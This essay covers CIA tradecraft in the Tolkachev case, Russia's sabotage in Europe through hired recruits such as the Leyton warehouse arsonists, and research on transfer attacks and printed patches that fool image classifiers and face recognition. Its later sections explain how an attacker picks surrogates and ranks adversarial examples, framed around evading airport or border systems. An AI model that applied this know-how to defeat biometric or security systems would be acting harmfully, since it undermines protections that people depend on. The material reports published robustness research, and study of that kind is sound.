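### The halt of 1977

Before this, the CIA had ignored Tolkachev for more than a year. He first approached the head of its Moscow station at a petrol station in January 1977, and had tried three more times by May. Headquarters feared that he was one of the false volunteers the KGB regularly sent out to identify CIA officers and have them expelled, and Washington wanted no scandal before a visit by the incoming secretary of state, Cyrus Vance.

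Then the station lost two agents. Aleksandr Ogorodnik, a foreign ministry official code-named Trigon, killed himself under questioning with poison that the CIA had given him at his request. Three weeks later, according to WCBE's *Moscow Rules*, the KGB seized Martha Peterson as she walked away from a package she had left for him, and the Soviet government expelled her the next day. The other agent was Anatoly Filatov, a colonel in military intelligence. Macmillan's *Our Spies Are Dying* describes his death sentence and the expulsion of his CIA officer, Vincent Crockett.

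Hoffman told WILL, an Illinois radio station, that Peterson's expulsion and the Moscow station's other troubles led the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, to stop its work. The Washington Times (2015), reviewing Hoffman's book, quotes the order as "a total stand-down", which barred the station from running agents or carrying out any operational act. The review also blames Turner for the CIA's failure to answer Tolkachev. Turner's order can only be part of the explanation, because headquarters had already turned down Tolkachev's first approaches in January and February, before Turner became director in March.

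In December 1977 Tolkachev sent two typed pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. Gus Hathaway, the new head of station, wanted to reply. Headquarters refused in January, saying that it could not risk losing another officer and that the material, though interesting, would not do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union. In February the Pentagon happened to tell the CIA that it badly wanted intelligence on this subject. Tolkachev approached Hathaway again with more material, and headquarters agreed to a reply. An officer reached him by telephone on 5 March 1978 and first met him on New Year's Day 1979, almost two years after his approach at the petrol station.

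The Pentagon's memo raised the value of what Tolkachev would bring if he was genuine. It contained no evidence about whether he was, but the CIA now needed less confidence that he was genuine to justify the risk of replying.

Hathaway had argued all along that the intelligence was worth the risk, and the CIA already had evidence that refusing all volunteers was harmful. Burton Gerber, an operations officer, had reviewed the files of every person who had volunteered in Moscow over about fifteen years and concluded that the agency was routinely turning away genuine ones. According to The Washington Times (2019), Gerber asked what an intelligence agency was for if it couldn't recruit agents. Richard Helms endorsed the finding as director. Helms left the post in 1973, so Gerber's review was a response to the suspicions of James Angleton, then head of counterintelligence, and not to Turner.

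The CIA's caution also shifted risk onto Tolkachev. He wrote that he had roamed the streets for hours looking for diplomatic cars and had gone back to them "tens of times" without finding a safe moment to pass anything. Each time the CIA refused him, he went out to look again. By March 1978 he was ready to give up.

Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA historian, has argued that the KGB controlled Tolkachev from the start. If so, the CIA was right to refuse his early approaches, and the seemingly undetected meetings are not evidence of how well its officers evaded surveillance. Dujmovic dismisses the theory as speculative. According to a 1979 memo that Royden cites, Tolkachev's first reports agreed fully with what the United States knew from photographs and intercepted signals.

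### Betrayal from inside

The KGB caught Peterson because it already knew who Trigon was and where she would leave the package, not because it had followed her. She later learned that Karl Koecher, a KGB mole who had worked as a CIA translator, had helped expose Trigon. The FBI did not arrest Koecher until 1984. In March 1978 Hathaway was still wondering whether the trouble was a mole, a broken code, a bugged embassy or a mistake on the street. Turner's halt kept officers out of danger for a time but could not stop a leak at home.

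Tolkachev's operation ended the same way. On 5 June 1985 his CIA officer ran into heavy surveillance and turned back. On 13 June the officer detected none. Near the meeting place he noticed only one odd thing, a woman talking loudly on a radio taxi phone, and an officer who turned back for every such oddity would seldom meet anyone. Then men in camouflage jumped out of the bushes. A detection run can show whether an officer is being followed, but the KGB did not need to follow this one because it already knew where he was going.

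The CIA could not rely on the agent's own signal either. An open window in Tolkachev's flat meant he was ready to meet, and the CIA saw it open on 13 June. If the CIA's date for his arrest is right, he had already been in custody for four days.

Royden has little doubt that Edward Lee Howard betrayed Tolkachev. The CIA briefed Howard on the case in early 1983 because he was due to go to Moscow and might handle Tolkachev there, then dismissed him that April over problems in a security check. According to press accounts Royden cites, Howard contacted the KGB in September 1984 and again in April 1985. Aldrich Ames, a serving CIA officer, also gave the KGB Tolkachev's name. *Article Exemplar 1 from Studies Writers Guide 2025*, a CIA history, dates Ames's sale of more than a dozen names to 13 June 1985. That is too late to explain Tolkachev's arrest on 9 June, but Ames had first passed secrets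 to the Soviets in April.

The CIA had been slow to consider the danger of a leak from within. When it learned of the 1983 investigation at Tolkachev's institute, headquarters reasoned that his report on the target-recognition system could not have leaked by April, because nobody outside the CIA had received it until June.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent has a 10 percent chance of being betrayed in each year of spying. His chance of escaping betrayal for six years is then about 53 percent. If he also attends 21 meetings in that time, each with a half-percent risk, his overall chance of survival falls to about 48 percent, so even perfect evasion on the street would gain him only 5 percentage points. Spacing the meetings out could easily do more harm than good, because 21 meetings at two a year would take more than ten years, and his chance of escaping betrayal for that long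 is about a third. On these assumptions, Tolkachev's hurry looks more sensible than it did to his handlers.

The precautions against surveillance may even have added to the danger. Officers could turn back without losing much, partly because several of them knew the case and could take each other's place, but any one of them could also sell what he knew about it.

### Cameras, biometrics and data trails

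In 1982, an officer needed a few hours without being followed to meet an agent. Schneier (2025), discussing a Washington Post article by David Ignatius, asked on his blog whether human spying has become impossible in an "age of ubiquitous digital surveillance". Ignatius wrote that for decades the CIA usually responded to such problems by relying more on officers who pose as bankers or consultants instead of embassy staff. These officers have also become easier to spot, because a cover job now needs a genuine digital history, including a LinkedIn profile without gaps. This is a journalist's account, not an official assessment. If it is right, these officers are more likely to be exposed than before, and because they have no diplomatic immunity, they risk prison rather than the expulsion that Tolkachev's officer risked.

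Recorded video also weakens the rule of turning back. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's post, observed that people on foot could only follow behind, whereas cameras at road junctions can show who passed half a day earlier. An officer who notices a follower can abandon a meeting, but has no such chance if somebody discovers the meeting in recordings a month later. If the security service comes to suspect an agent for some other reason, old footage may reveal everyone the agent has met.

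Biometrics can also make failures spread. An officer can't change their face or fingerprints, so once a border system has recorded them under one name, every later journey under a different name is at risk.

Robinson, who says he once designed biometric systems, thinks that their makers exaggerate how hard they are to fool. If a system checks a person's walk, arm swing and head movement, and an impostor has a 1 percent chance of passing each check, a salesman may multiply the three and claim odds of a million to one. But someone who has learned to imitate a walk will probably get the arms and head right as well, and Robinson guesses in a comment thread that the true odds might be nearer 120 to one. Even then, an officer would be caught and sent to prison in about 119 of every 120 attempts. A service that cannot make capture less likely can still lose less from each capture by using people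 it considers expendable, as Russia has done with hired recruits in Europe.

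## Russian sabotage in Europe by hired recruits

Russia's recent sabotage in Europe is hard to explain if states avoid methods that are likely to fail. European governments expelled about 400 Russian intelligence officers in 2022, according to StratNews Global's *Russia's Expanding Sabotage Threatens Europe*. Russia then reportedly began hiring strangers online, often for a few hundred euros, to set fires, daub graffiti and photograph military sites. Russia denies this.

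The risk firm Dragonfly estimates that Russian officers carried out 64 percent of incidents before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024 (Cole, 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*). The recruits who replaced them are often poorly trained or equipped. Their operations are prone to detection, disruption or failure, according to *The scale of Russian sabotage operations against Europe's critical infrastructure*, a 2025 study by Edwards and Seidenstein from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. Russia's planners seem willing to send almost anyone, whereas CIA officers in Moscow went home if they suspected that someone was following them.

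### The warehouse in Leyton

On the night of 20 March 2024, three men drove to an industrial estate in Leyton, east London, and burned a warehouse. The sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) describe how they came to be there.

Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old cocaine dealer from Leicester, had joined a channel on the messaging app Telegram in June 2023 to contact the Wagner Group, a mercenary company that the Russian state was then bringing under direct control. He was soon exchanging messages with two accounts called Privet Bot and Lucky Strike. Another Telegram channel, with more than 500,000 subscribers, ran at least eight advertisements in 2023 and 2024 urging people in Europe to write to Privet Bot.

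Earl offered the job to Jake Reeves, a contact who worked at Gatwick airport, and did not go to the fire himself. Reeves passed it to Nii Kojo Mensah, a friend from college, and Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. Reeves later said he had expected £8,000 for arranging the fire, and Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000.

Two companies that used the warehouse sent goods to Ukraine, including Starlink satellite equipment. Rose splashed petrol around the outside and lit it while Mensah livestreamed video of him to Earl. Asmena waited in the car. Sixty firefighters fought the fire, which did about £1.3 million of damage.

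The attack was careless. Security cameras recorded Mensah and Rose, and Rose dropped a large knife. A lorry driver in his cab beside the building tried to put the fire out. Nobody was hurt, though a block with flats on its upper floors stood five metres from the warehouse.

Earl's contacts criticised the work and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received 5,000 euros in cryptocurrency, but he told Reeves that the job had fallen short of Wagner's standards and that there would be no money. He may have said this so he could keep the money himself. There is no evidence that Mensah received his £20,000.

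By then Earl was planning to attack a Russian dissident's wine shop and restaurant in Mayfair and kidnap the owner. Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire. They arrested Reeves and Mensah the following week, and Rose and Asmena on 1 August.

In October 2025 the judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in custody and six on licence for the fire, the Mayfair plot and drug dealing. Reeves received 13 years, Mensah 10, Rose almost 10 and Asmena 8, each including a year on licence. A sixth man, Ashton Evans, received 10 years for dealing drugs and for failing to tell the police what he knew. The judge said the operation had exposed no Russian national to discovery or capture.

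For Wagner, the fire was a success despite the complaints. If Earl's figure is right, it cost 5,000 euros and did more than 250 times as much damage. The police caught all five men who arranged and set it, but by then the warehouse had burned. Wagner lost Earl's help with the next attack because of the arrests.

### Counting attacks and failures

Counts of Russian sabotage differ because organisations include different kinds of incident. The IISS includes both suspected and confirmed cases. *How Russia is waging a shadow war against the West. Data analysis*, which uses IISS data, gives 6 incidents in 2022, 13 in 2023 and 44 in 2024. Some of the IISS cases involve ships dragging their anchors across undersea cables, which has little to do with recruits hired on Telegram. The narrower CSIS count of arson and serious sabotage, quoted in RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, rises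 from 2 in 2022 to 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024.

The Associated Press counts incidents, including cyberattacks, propaganda and espionage, that Western officials blame on Russia, groups linked to it or its ally Belarus. AP had documented 59 by March 2025. AP's *Russia is trying to overwhelm Europe with its sabotage campaign* reported 145 that December, and *A man who set fire to homes linked to Starmer* (Burrows, 2026) reported at least 192 by June 2026. The count omits attacks that no official publicly blames on Russia, and it can rise when officials make new accusations about old events.

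ACLED, which tracks political violence, mapped 190 events since 2022 in which it suspected Russian involvement. It included only incidents that caused physical damage and significant disruption, so its data omit attempts that had no effect. Some of the events may also turn out to be unconnected to Russia.

Of these datasets, only the one from two research organisations, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and GLOBSEC, has published separate counts of successes and failures. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*, they identified 110 incidents between January 2022 and July 2025, of which 89 succeeded and 21 were foiled. With a success rate of 81 percent, the method seems fairly reliable.

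It is probably too high, though. A burning warehouse makes the news, but a recruit who takes the money and does nothing may never be noticed, and security services may keep a foiled plot secret. Attribution is also slow. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) raised the total to 151, but only 12 of the 41 added incidents had happened since mid-2025, and the rest were older cases that had only now come to light. This delay could also explain some of the slowdown that the IISS saw in the first half of 2025, which RFE/RL's *Russian Sabotage Operations In Europe Have Quadrupled Since 2023* describes as unexplained.

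German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, while ICCT attributes 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. Nobody knows how many of the others were Russian, or how many of those failed. The view that hired recruits often fail is therefore based more on the judgement of people who have studied the cases than on a measured failure rate.

### Who pays for a failure

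Even if recruits often fail, using them can make sense for the sponsor, because it chooses the method but the recruits are the ones who go to prison. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will suffer the consequences.

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the sponsor. A trained officer would succeed 80 percent of the time, but if he failed, his capture would lose the sponsor 500 in skills, secrets and diplomatic standing. A recruit would succeed only 30 percent of the time, but a failure would lose the sponsor only 5. On average, the sponsor would lose 20 per attempt by using the officer and gain 26.5 by using the recruit. To break even, the sponsor would need the officer to succeed about 83 percent of the time, but the recruit only about 5 percent. The sponsor could also hire ten recruits, and if their chances were independent, the chance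 of at least one success would be 97 percent.

The recruit's calculation is very different. If Mensah valued a year of freedom at the £20,000 he hoped to earn, his nine years in custody cost him £180,000. He would have needed a 90 percent chance of being paid and staying free to break even.

Russia's handlers seem to treat a failed attack as a minor loss and try again. ICCT describes a network run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, that tried twice in September 2024 to burn the premises of a Lithuanian company making military equipment for Ukraine. It used a different pair of men each time, and the second pair failed to set the equipment alight. In another case, after a recruit failed to burn down a house, the handlers offered a bounty for the arson in a white supremacist Telegram group, falsely claiming that people of colour lived in the house.

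The terms of payment also pass some of the cost of failure to the recruits. For the Mayfair attack, Earl told Evans that he would get no more than a quarter of the fee unless the building burned down completely.

Sponsors of such attacks still have something to lose. In August 2026 a drone with a detonator was found beside a Ukrainian transport plane at Leipzig airport. The German government blamed Russia on 1 September, Euronews reported in *Russia behind Leipzig airport drone 'attack,' Berlin says* (2026). Russia's consulate in Bonn closed the same day, according to YAC News' *Germany attacked by Russian saboteurs, Russia consulate shuts down* (2026).

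A clumsy recruit can also do far more damage than the sponsor wants. Dragonfly's chief intelligence officer told Cole that a death in one of these attacks could be a significant escalation. The Leyton fire could have spread to the flats five metres away, and Wagner would then have had to worry about Britain's response. Privet Bot told Earl to get proper approval from him for the next fire and to tell him the time and place in advance, so he cared at least somewhat about how his recruits worked.

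### A shortage of officers

A shortage of officers may not fully explain Russia's turn to recruits, although the timing fits and Edwards and Seidenstein link the change to the expulsions. KCSI's *A new era of Russian sabotage* reports that during the Cold War Moscow gave most of its high-risk covert operations, such as assassinations and kidnappings, to contractors, who were often citizens of third countries. This suggests that Moscow wanted expendable people even when it had officers available.

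Russia had also recently seen the consequences a failed operation could have. After the 2018 attempt to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, Britain blamed Moscow, and Western countries expelled large numbers of Russian diplomats and spies. Dominic Murphy, a lead investigator in that case, also oversaw the first inquiry into three fires in May 2025 at property linked to the British prime minister, Keir Starmer. He told Burrows that the fires resembled Russian state-backed sabotage. A court convicted the Ukrainian recruit who set them, but his handler, known as "El Money", escaped, and the police said they had no evidence of state backing. Britain has not publicly blamed Russia for the fires.

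The two explanations also overlap, because losing an officer does more damage when hundreds of others have already left and a replacement is harder to find. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) says Russia is trying to rebuild its networks. If it succeeds, the explanations will be easier to tell apart. If recruits still did the dangerous work, that would suggest they were never just a substitute for officers.

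Russia hasn't relied only on hired recruits, however. German investigators suspect two men of the Leipzig attempt, and Zoria (2026) describes them as a Russian intelligence operative and a Belarusian petty criminal. But about 95 percent of the 172 perpetrators in ICCT's data had no formal ties to Russian intelligence. The true share could be lower, because police may find it easier to catch amateurs than professionals.

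### The value of a failed attack

Russia may also gain from attacks that fail. If the alarm and expense they cause benefit Russia more than the failure harms it, an attack is worth attempting however small its chance of success. Officials have warned that even amateurish plots can spread fear and discourage companies from doing business with Ukraine (The Brussels Times, *European security agencies warned about Russian sabotage plans*, 2026). Redstall's *Acts of sabotage linked to Russia surge in Europe* (2025) reports that European intelligence services now spend as much time on Russian interference as on terrorism.

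Poland deployed 10,000 troops to guard infrastructure after explosives damaged a railway there in November 2025, although nobody was hurt and the damage was limited. The attack only partly failed, because a bomb did go off under a freight train. ICCT says one of the three attackers reportedly had long-standing ties to Russian intelligence and had already taken part in a failed attack on a factory in Ukraine, so the attack was not entirely the work of novices.

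The handlers' behaviour suggests that a failed attack is worth less to them than a successful one. Earl's contacts withheld money over a clumsy fire, and the Lithuanian network tried again. El Money complained to his recruit that the street was "all dead quiet" and that no article had appeared. An attack that nobody notices causes no alarm, so the handler still needs the recruit to achieve something, even if it is only a convincing video.

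### Why the recruits agree

Many recruits don't know what they are agreeing to. The prosecution accepted that Reeves, Mensah, Rose and Asmena learned the purpose of the Leyton fire only afterwards. Reeves said someone online had told him the target was a "bad person". The four could hardly estimate their punishment correctly, because it depended partly on facts Earl had not told them. The judge ruled that the fire's connection to terrorism made their offence more serious, but she gave it less weight because they hadn't known about it. The sentencing guideline for the arson started at six years, and Mensah received ten.

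The way handlers assign work can also make it seem safer than it is. ICCT finds that they often begin with small, easy tasks and raise the pay and the danger later. El Money's recruit put up posters before he set fires. Putting up posters without trouble teaches a recruit little about his chance of getting away with arson. El Money's recruit also told the court that El Money had threatened him, so he may have thought that refusing was dangerous too.

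Money was the main motive for nearly everyone in ICCT's data, and many were poor, in debt or very young. At least 25 of the 172 people were 21 or younger. In the Leyton case, Asmena was effectively homeless and Reeves wanted money for ketamine. But Earl had a profitable drug business and knew whom he was working for. ICCT classes his group as pro-Kremlin believers, but the judge thought his stated support for Russia might have been role play and attributed his crimes to greed.

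Some of the men did think about the penalty. When Earl offered Evans the Mayfair job, Evans wanted to do it without hurting anyone, because otherwise it would be "'terror' level serious", and he asked whether a fire would do instead of a bomb. He was looking for a method that would bring a lighter sentence if he were caught, not one less likely to fail. He told police, however, that he had only been stringing Earl along.

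Offenders seem on average to mind risk less than other people do, but a recruiter such as Privet Bot doesn't need the average offender to accept. An advertisement to half a million subscribers can succeed with a handful of replies, even if most readers are very cautious. Those replies are likely to come from people who are unusually desperate or who badly underestimate the danger.

The judge said the sentences had to send a clear signal to other potential recruits. Longer sentences make failure worse for the recruits but hardly any worse for their sponsor. They would restrain Russia only if they made recruits scarce, expensive or willing to inform on their handlers. But a man who thinks he is being paid £20,000 to burn a "bad person's" warehouse has no reason to think that a sentence for terrorism applies to him.

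## An attacker with one chance against an unseen model

When a recruit failed to burn a building, his Russian handlers could send someone else. Richards and colleagues study an attacker who gets only one chance to launch a transfer attack.

One of the study's examples is a hospital that uses a model to judge pain from patients' faces. A patient who wants drugs could collect pictures and train a similar model, but wouldn't know which types and levels of pain the hospital's model distinguishes. Malware authors have the same difficulty, because anti-virus companies sort malware into very different families. The study mentions biometrics in passing and does not discuss espionage or surveillance. Its closest statement about cautious attackers is the aside "Assuming an attacker would not engage in a campaign with high uncertainty".

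In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) argued that researchers had exaggerated the threat of transfer attacks by ignoring how much attackers fear failure. Their examples were a state's cyber-espionage team and someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition. They wrote that the airport attacker would find even an 80 percent chance of success unacceptable and would want absolute certainty. By the break-even formula, 80 percent is too low only if the harm from capture is more than four times the benefit of success. It may also be the best chance available, and Katzir and Elovici do not compare it with the odds of getting through on a forged passport.

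### Varying what the two models share

Richards and colleagues trained pairs of models, a surrogate for the attacker and a target for the defender. Each model learned half of the classes (categories) in a data set from half of the images. This let the researchers vary how many classes the two models had in common, and what fraction of the images in those classes, from none to all, without changing the amount of training data. Both models had the same architecture, which favours the attacker.

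The adversarial examples came from projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that most increases the surrogate's error. No pixel could change by more than 0.3. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is nearly ten times the limit in many tests on small photographs, which also favours the attacker.

The success rate is the fall in the target's accuracy on the shared classes. If accuracy drops from 70 to 35 percent, the success rate is 35 percent, even though the target now misclassifies half of the images it used to recognise.

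One would expect an attack to work better when the surrogate and the target have more in common. The correlations with success did not follow that pattern consistently:

| Data set | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 kinds, larger pictures) | 0.22 | 0.82 |

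Attacks worked better on CIFAR-100 when the models shared fewer classes, and on CIFAR-10 when they shared fewer images. On Mini-ImageNet, the success rate was 35 percent when the models shared half their classes and three-quarters of the images, higher than at any neighbouring combination. Richards and colleagues have no theory that explains this.

Some of the results followed the expected pattern. On both data sets with 100 classes, attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker shared more of the target's training images. But an attacker who cannot see the target's training data does not know how much of it they share, and cannot tell in advance which row of the table their own problem will resemble.

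Richards and colleagues repeated each combination five times with different random selections. Their most consistent finding was that results on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet varied more when the models shared fewer classes. The attackers who knew least about the target were therefore also the least able to predict how well their attack would work.

### A lower bound on success

An adversarial example often works by pushing an image towards a similar class, such as from one breed of dog to another. This fails if the target wasn't trained on the second breed. To avoid relying on similar classes, Richards and colleagues calculated 100 changes to the image at every step, each with a different random selection of the surrogate's classes hidden, and averaged them. The average should work whichever classes the target was trained on.

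On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, this masked attack succeeded more often when the surrogate and target had a larger share of images in common, but the number of shared classes made almost no difference. An attacker can therefore test the attack on a practice target that shares few classes and no images with the surrogate, treat the result as a lower bound on success, and compare it with the minimum the campaign needs.

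The masked attack is reliable, but it gives up the easy classes, and with them the chance of an unusually good result when the target happens to share them. Richards and colleagues present the success rates as heat maps and give no overall figure for the average loss. The masked attacks also took about 3,700 hours on graphics processors, compared with about 310 hours to train all the models for one data set.

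An average of five runs is also unreliable as a lower bound. Even if the real target were just one more run of the same kind, it would have a one-in-six chance of doing worse than all five. To reduce that chance to one in 20, the attacker would need 19 practice runs and would have to use the worst of them as the bound.

A real target may also differ in kind from the surrogate. Even when the surrogate and target shared no training images, both halves of the data came from one collection, which the same people had gathered and labelled in the same way. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) made the separation more realistic. While trying to test the models of large technology companies, they had realised that they did not know what data to train a surrogate on. So they collected two sets of pictures for each of three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, one through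 Google and the other through Bing. They also varied the architecture and the balance between the two classes.

In about 13,000 tests, mismatches of all three kinds noticeably weakened the attacks. Alecci and colleagues point out that a real attacker does not know which mismatches apply. They also found that simple ways of obscuring an image worked, which supports the claim that attackers often have an easier option than making an adversarial example.

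### Checking the figure of 33 percent

Raff and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 as showing that attacks with imperfect knowledge succeed at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for white-box attacks. The original study does not quite support either number, since it reports a 35 percent success rate on Mini-ImageNet and gives no rate for white-box attacks.

The two percentages also measure different things. A success rate defined as a fall in accuracy cannot reach 100 percent unless the target made no mistakes before the attack. If the target was 70 percent accurate, a fall of 33 points means the attack turned 47 percent of its correct answers into wrong ones. Imperfect knowledge probably makes attacks much less successful, but the comparison exaggerates the effect.

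Raff and colleagues also cite the study for their advice that retraining a model every quarter can dramatically reduce the success of attacks, but Richards and colleagues did not test retraining over time. Their results make the advice plausible, since a retrained model has usually seen somewhat different data, but do not measure how much protection retraining gives. Despite their low estimate of success, Raff and colleagues class evasion by an attacker with partial knowledge as a realistic threat.

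### Predicting whether one example will work

An attacker with one chance needs to know whether a particular adversarial example will fool a model they haven't seen, but Katzir and Elovici argue that this is practically impossible to predict.

The experiment strongly favored the attacker, because the surrogate and the 100 targets had the same architecture and training data and differed only in the random numbers from which training began. An adversarial example fooled an average of 8 percent of the targets on handwritten digits and 36 percent on CIFAR-10. When the target also had to give the same wrong answer as the surrogate, these rates fell to 2 and 23 percent. The lower rates are more relevant to a traveller who has to pass as a particular person, and the higher rates to one who only wants to avoid recognition.

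Changing the surrogate's random starting point also changed which examples worked. Excluding examples that fooled no target, two almost identical surrogates agreed only 27 percent of the time on whether an example would fool a given target. Katzir and Elovici then replaced the neural networks they were attacking with random forests, a quite different type of model. The average success rate on digits rose from 8 to 74 percent, and an example's success against one type was only weakly correlated with its success against the other (0.24). An attacker who had practiced on neural networks would have done far better against random forests than the practice runs suggested, but could not have known this in advance.

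These rates are probably lower than a serious attacker would achieve. Katzir and Elovici used a method that stops altering the image just after the surrogate's classification changes, so the same image may well fail to fool a slightly different target. An attacker who cared about reliability would alter the image more.

In their data on digits, the chance of success varied widely between images but very little among examples made from the same image. An attacker who can train 100 practice targets could therefore find out which images are promising starting points.

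Elovici later helped to develop this idea. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, consider an attacker at an airport or a bank who has only one or a few chances. The attacker makes many candidate examples with one surrogate, tries them on several others and uses the candidate that fools the most. The score estimates

$$S(x')=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim F}\left[\mathbf{1}\left(f(x')\neq y\right)\right]$$

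where *x*′ is the candidate, *y* is the correct answer and *F* is the set of models that the target might be, given what the attacker knows. Choosing candidates this way raised the success rate from about 20 percent to nearly the best that an attacker could have achieved by testing them on the target itself. In some scenarios it reached 100 percent.

This largely answers the claim that prediction is impossible, provided the attacker's surrogates resemble the target. The random forest result shows what can go wrong if they don't. Ranking also helps some attackers more than others. A malware author can pick the most promising of many files, but a traveller can only choose between alterations of one face, and on the digits the choice of alteration made little difference.

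### Not knowing whether the target has a defence

Another thing the attacker may not know is whether the defender has hardened the target, usually by adversarial training, which means including adversarial examples in the training data. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine transfer attacks on 181 models, with and without defences. Attackers did best when they guessed correctly and used the same kind of surrogate as the target. The results for one of the strongest attacks, on CIFAR-10, show how often the target gave a wrong answer:

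| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.6% | 15.7% |
| Defended | 29.8% | 29.5% |

Without any attack, the undefended targets were wrong 6 percent of the time and the defended ones 12 percent.

The attacker must choose between a better average and a better lower bound. If the attacker thinks the target is equally likely to have a defence or not, the measured results average 51 percent for the undefended surrogate and 30 percent for the defended one. The undefended surrogate has the better average whenever the chance of an undefended target is above about 20 percent. That chance may often be much higher, since Raff and colleagues cite a survey in which only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

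Someone with a single image to get past the target should therefore usually choose the undefended surrogate, even if failure means prison. Someone releasing a thousand images who needs at least 250 to succeed should choose the defended surrogate, which can be expected to reach that number either way. A minimum success rate can justify choosing the more reliable surrogate even for an attacker who doesn't mind unknown odds.

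Even a dependable 30 percent chance of success is worth taking only if the loss from failure is less than about two-fifths of the gain from success. Almost no one who faces prison meets that condition.

Fenaux and colleagues also calculated how much an attacker gains from learning whether the target has a defence. The gain was at most about one percentage point, because they assumed a defender who chooses the best strategy and therefore nearly always uses a defence. If the target were as likely to have a defence as not, the gain would be about 7 points, based on the figures in the table.

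Their study may still overstate the attacker's chances, since the surrogates and targets were trained on the same classes from the same public data sets. But most earlier tests used only undefended surrogates, which made attacks on defended models look weaker than they are. Fenaux and colleagues report in their published summary that, averaged over all nine attacks, using a defended surrogate raised a defended CIFAR-10 model's error rate by 8.1 points, while using an undefended one raised it by only 2.5. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns, however, that permissive tests can overstate how well attacks transfer when the surrogate happens to suit the target.

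Adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable. When Richards and colleagues adversarially trained both models on Mini-ImageNet, the target was up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack than one trained normally, and the harm was greater when the models shared fewer classes. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, found a similar effect in models that detect faked faces. One form of adversarial training cut the average success of attacks built on a different type of detector from 69 to 37 percent on familiar kinds of image, but raised it from 56 to 66 percent on images from another collection.

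Serrano and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that transfer attacks can be strong. PGD fooled a detector 99.6 percent of the time when the attacker had the same model, and 89.8 percent of the time when the attacker had a different type of detector. At 89.8 percent, an attack is worthwhile on average if the loss from failure is less than about 8.8 times the gain from success. However, the surrogates and targets were trained on the same data. That may be realistic where everyone trains on the same few public collections, but Richards and colleagues set out to study a different situation.

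On images from the other collection, PGD's success rate fell to about two-thirds. Both models had still been trained on the original collection, so this result doesn't show how well the attack works when the attacker lacks the target's training data. Two-thirds is also not far above one-half, the error rate of a detector that guesses at random between real and fake.

### Attack success and ordinary errors

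A high attack success rate can make a model look generally unreliable. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, tested whether it is, by mixing an attack with random noise while keeping the total size of the change the same. For one common way of measuring size, the chance of an error is

$$R=\Pr_{\xi\sim N(\kappa v,\,I)}\left[f\!\left(x+r\,\frac{\xi}{\lVert \xi\rVert}\right)\neq y\right]$$

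where *v* is the direction of the attack, *r* is its size and *ξ* is the random mixture. When *κ* is zero the change is pure noise, and as *κ* grows it becomes the original attack.

On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, a version of PGD succeeded on 99.9 percent of images. At a *κ* of about 20, which Rossolini treats as still close to ordinary noise, the same attack caused errors only 5.3 percent of the time. A model that an attacker can nearly always fool may therefore seldom fail by accident, so an attack's published success rate is a bad estimate of everyday risk.

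Adversarial examples may still be robust enough to use. At a *κ* of 20, only about 5 percent of the change is in the attack's direction. When that share rises to about 17 percent, the attack works a quarter of the time. An attacker could lose much of the intended pattern to random noise and still have some chance of success, though blur, shadow and a turned head distort the pattern in ways that are not random.

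### From small pictures to a real target

The experiments behind the lower bound used very small pictures, at most 84 pixels square. Richards and colleagues also tried ImageNet, a much larger collection, but had enough computing time for only one run of each combination, so they could not measure how much the results varied. They estimated that the full experiment would take about 40,000 hours of processing, which a state could easily pay for but a patient looking for painkillers could not.

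The attacker could not find out whether the practice target resembles the real one by using more computing power. The bound covers differences in classes and images, which the experiments varied, but not a different architecture or an unfamiliar defence. A border system that compares a traveller's face with one passport photograph may also have no list of classes to hide. If an intelligence service could find out which commercial system the border guards use, it could learn more by buying that system than by training a thousand surrogates.

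All these attacks also altered image files directly. A traveller cannot edit the picture a border camera takes, so they have to put the pattern on their face, hat or shirt and hope that enough of it reaches the model.

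## Printed patterns worn to defeat cameras

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a vision model err when someone wears it or attaches it to an object. Researchers have tested patterned glasses, hats and clothes since 2016. The first tests targeted face recognition, which identifies whose face is in a picture. Most later ones targeted person detectors, which locate people in a picture without identifying them. Someone who fools a detector stays out of automatic counts, alerts and searches, but anyone watching the screen can still see them.

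A traveller at a passport gate has to fool face recognition and pass as the person in the passport, since an officer will probably check anyone the system doesn't recognise.

### Glasses and a hat

In 2016 three researchers wore glasses with patterned frames to try to fool two face-recognition networks, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143. Both training sets included the researchers, who also knew the internals of both networks. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs.

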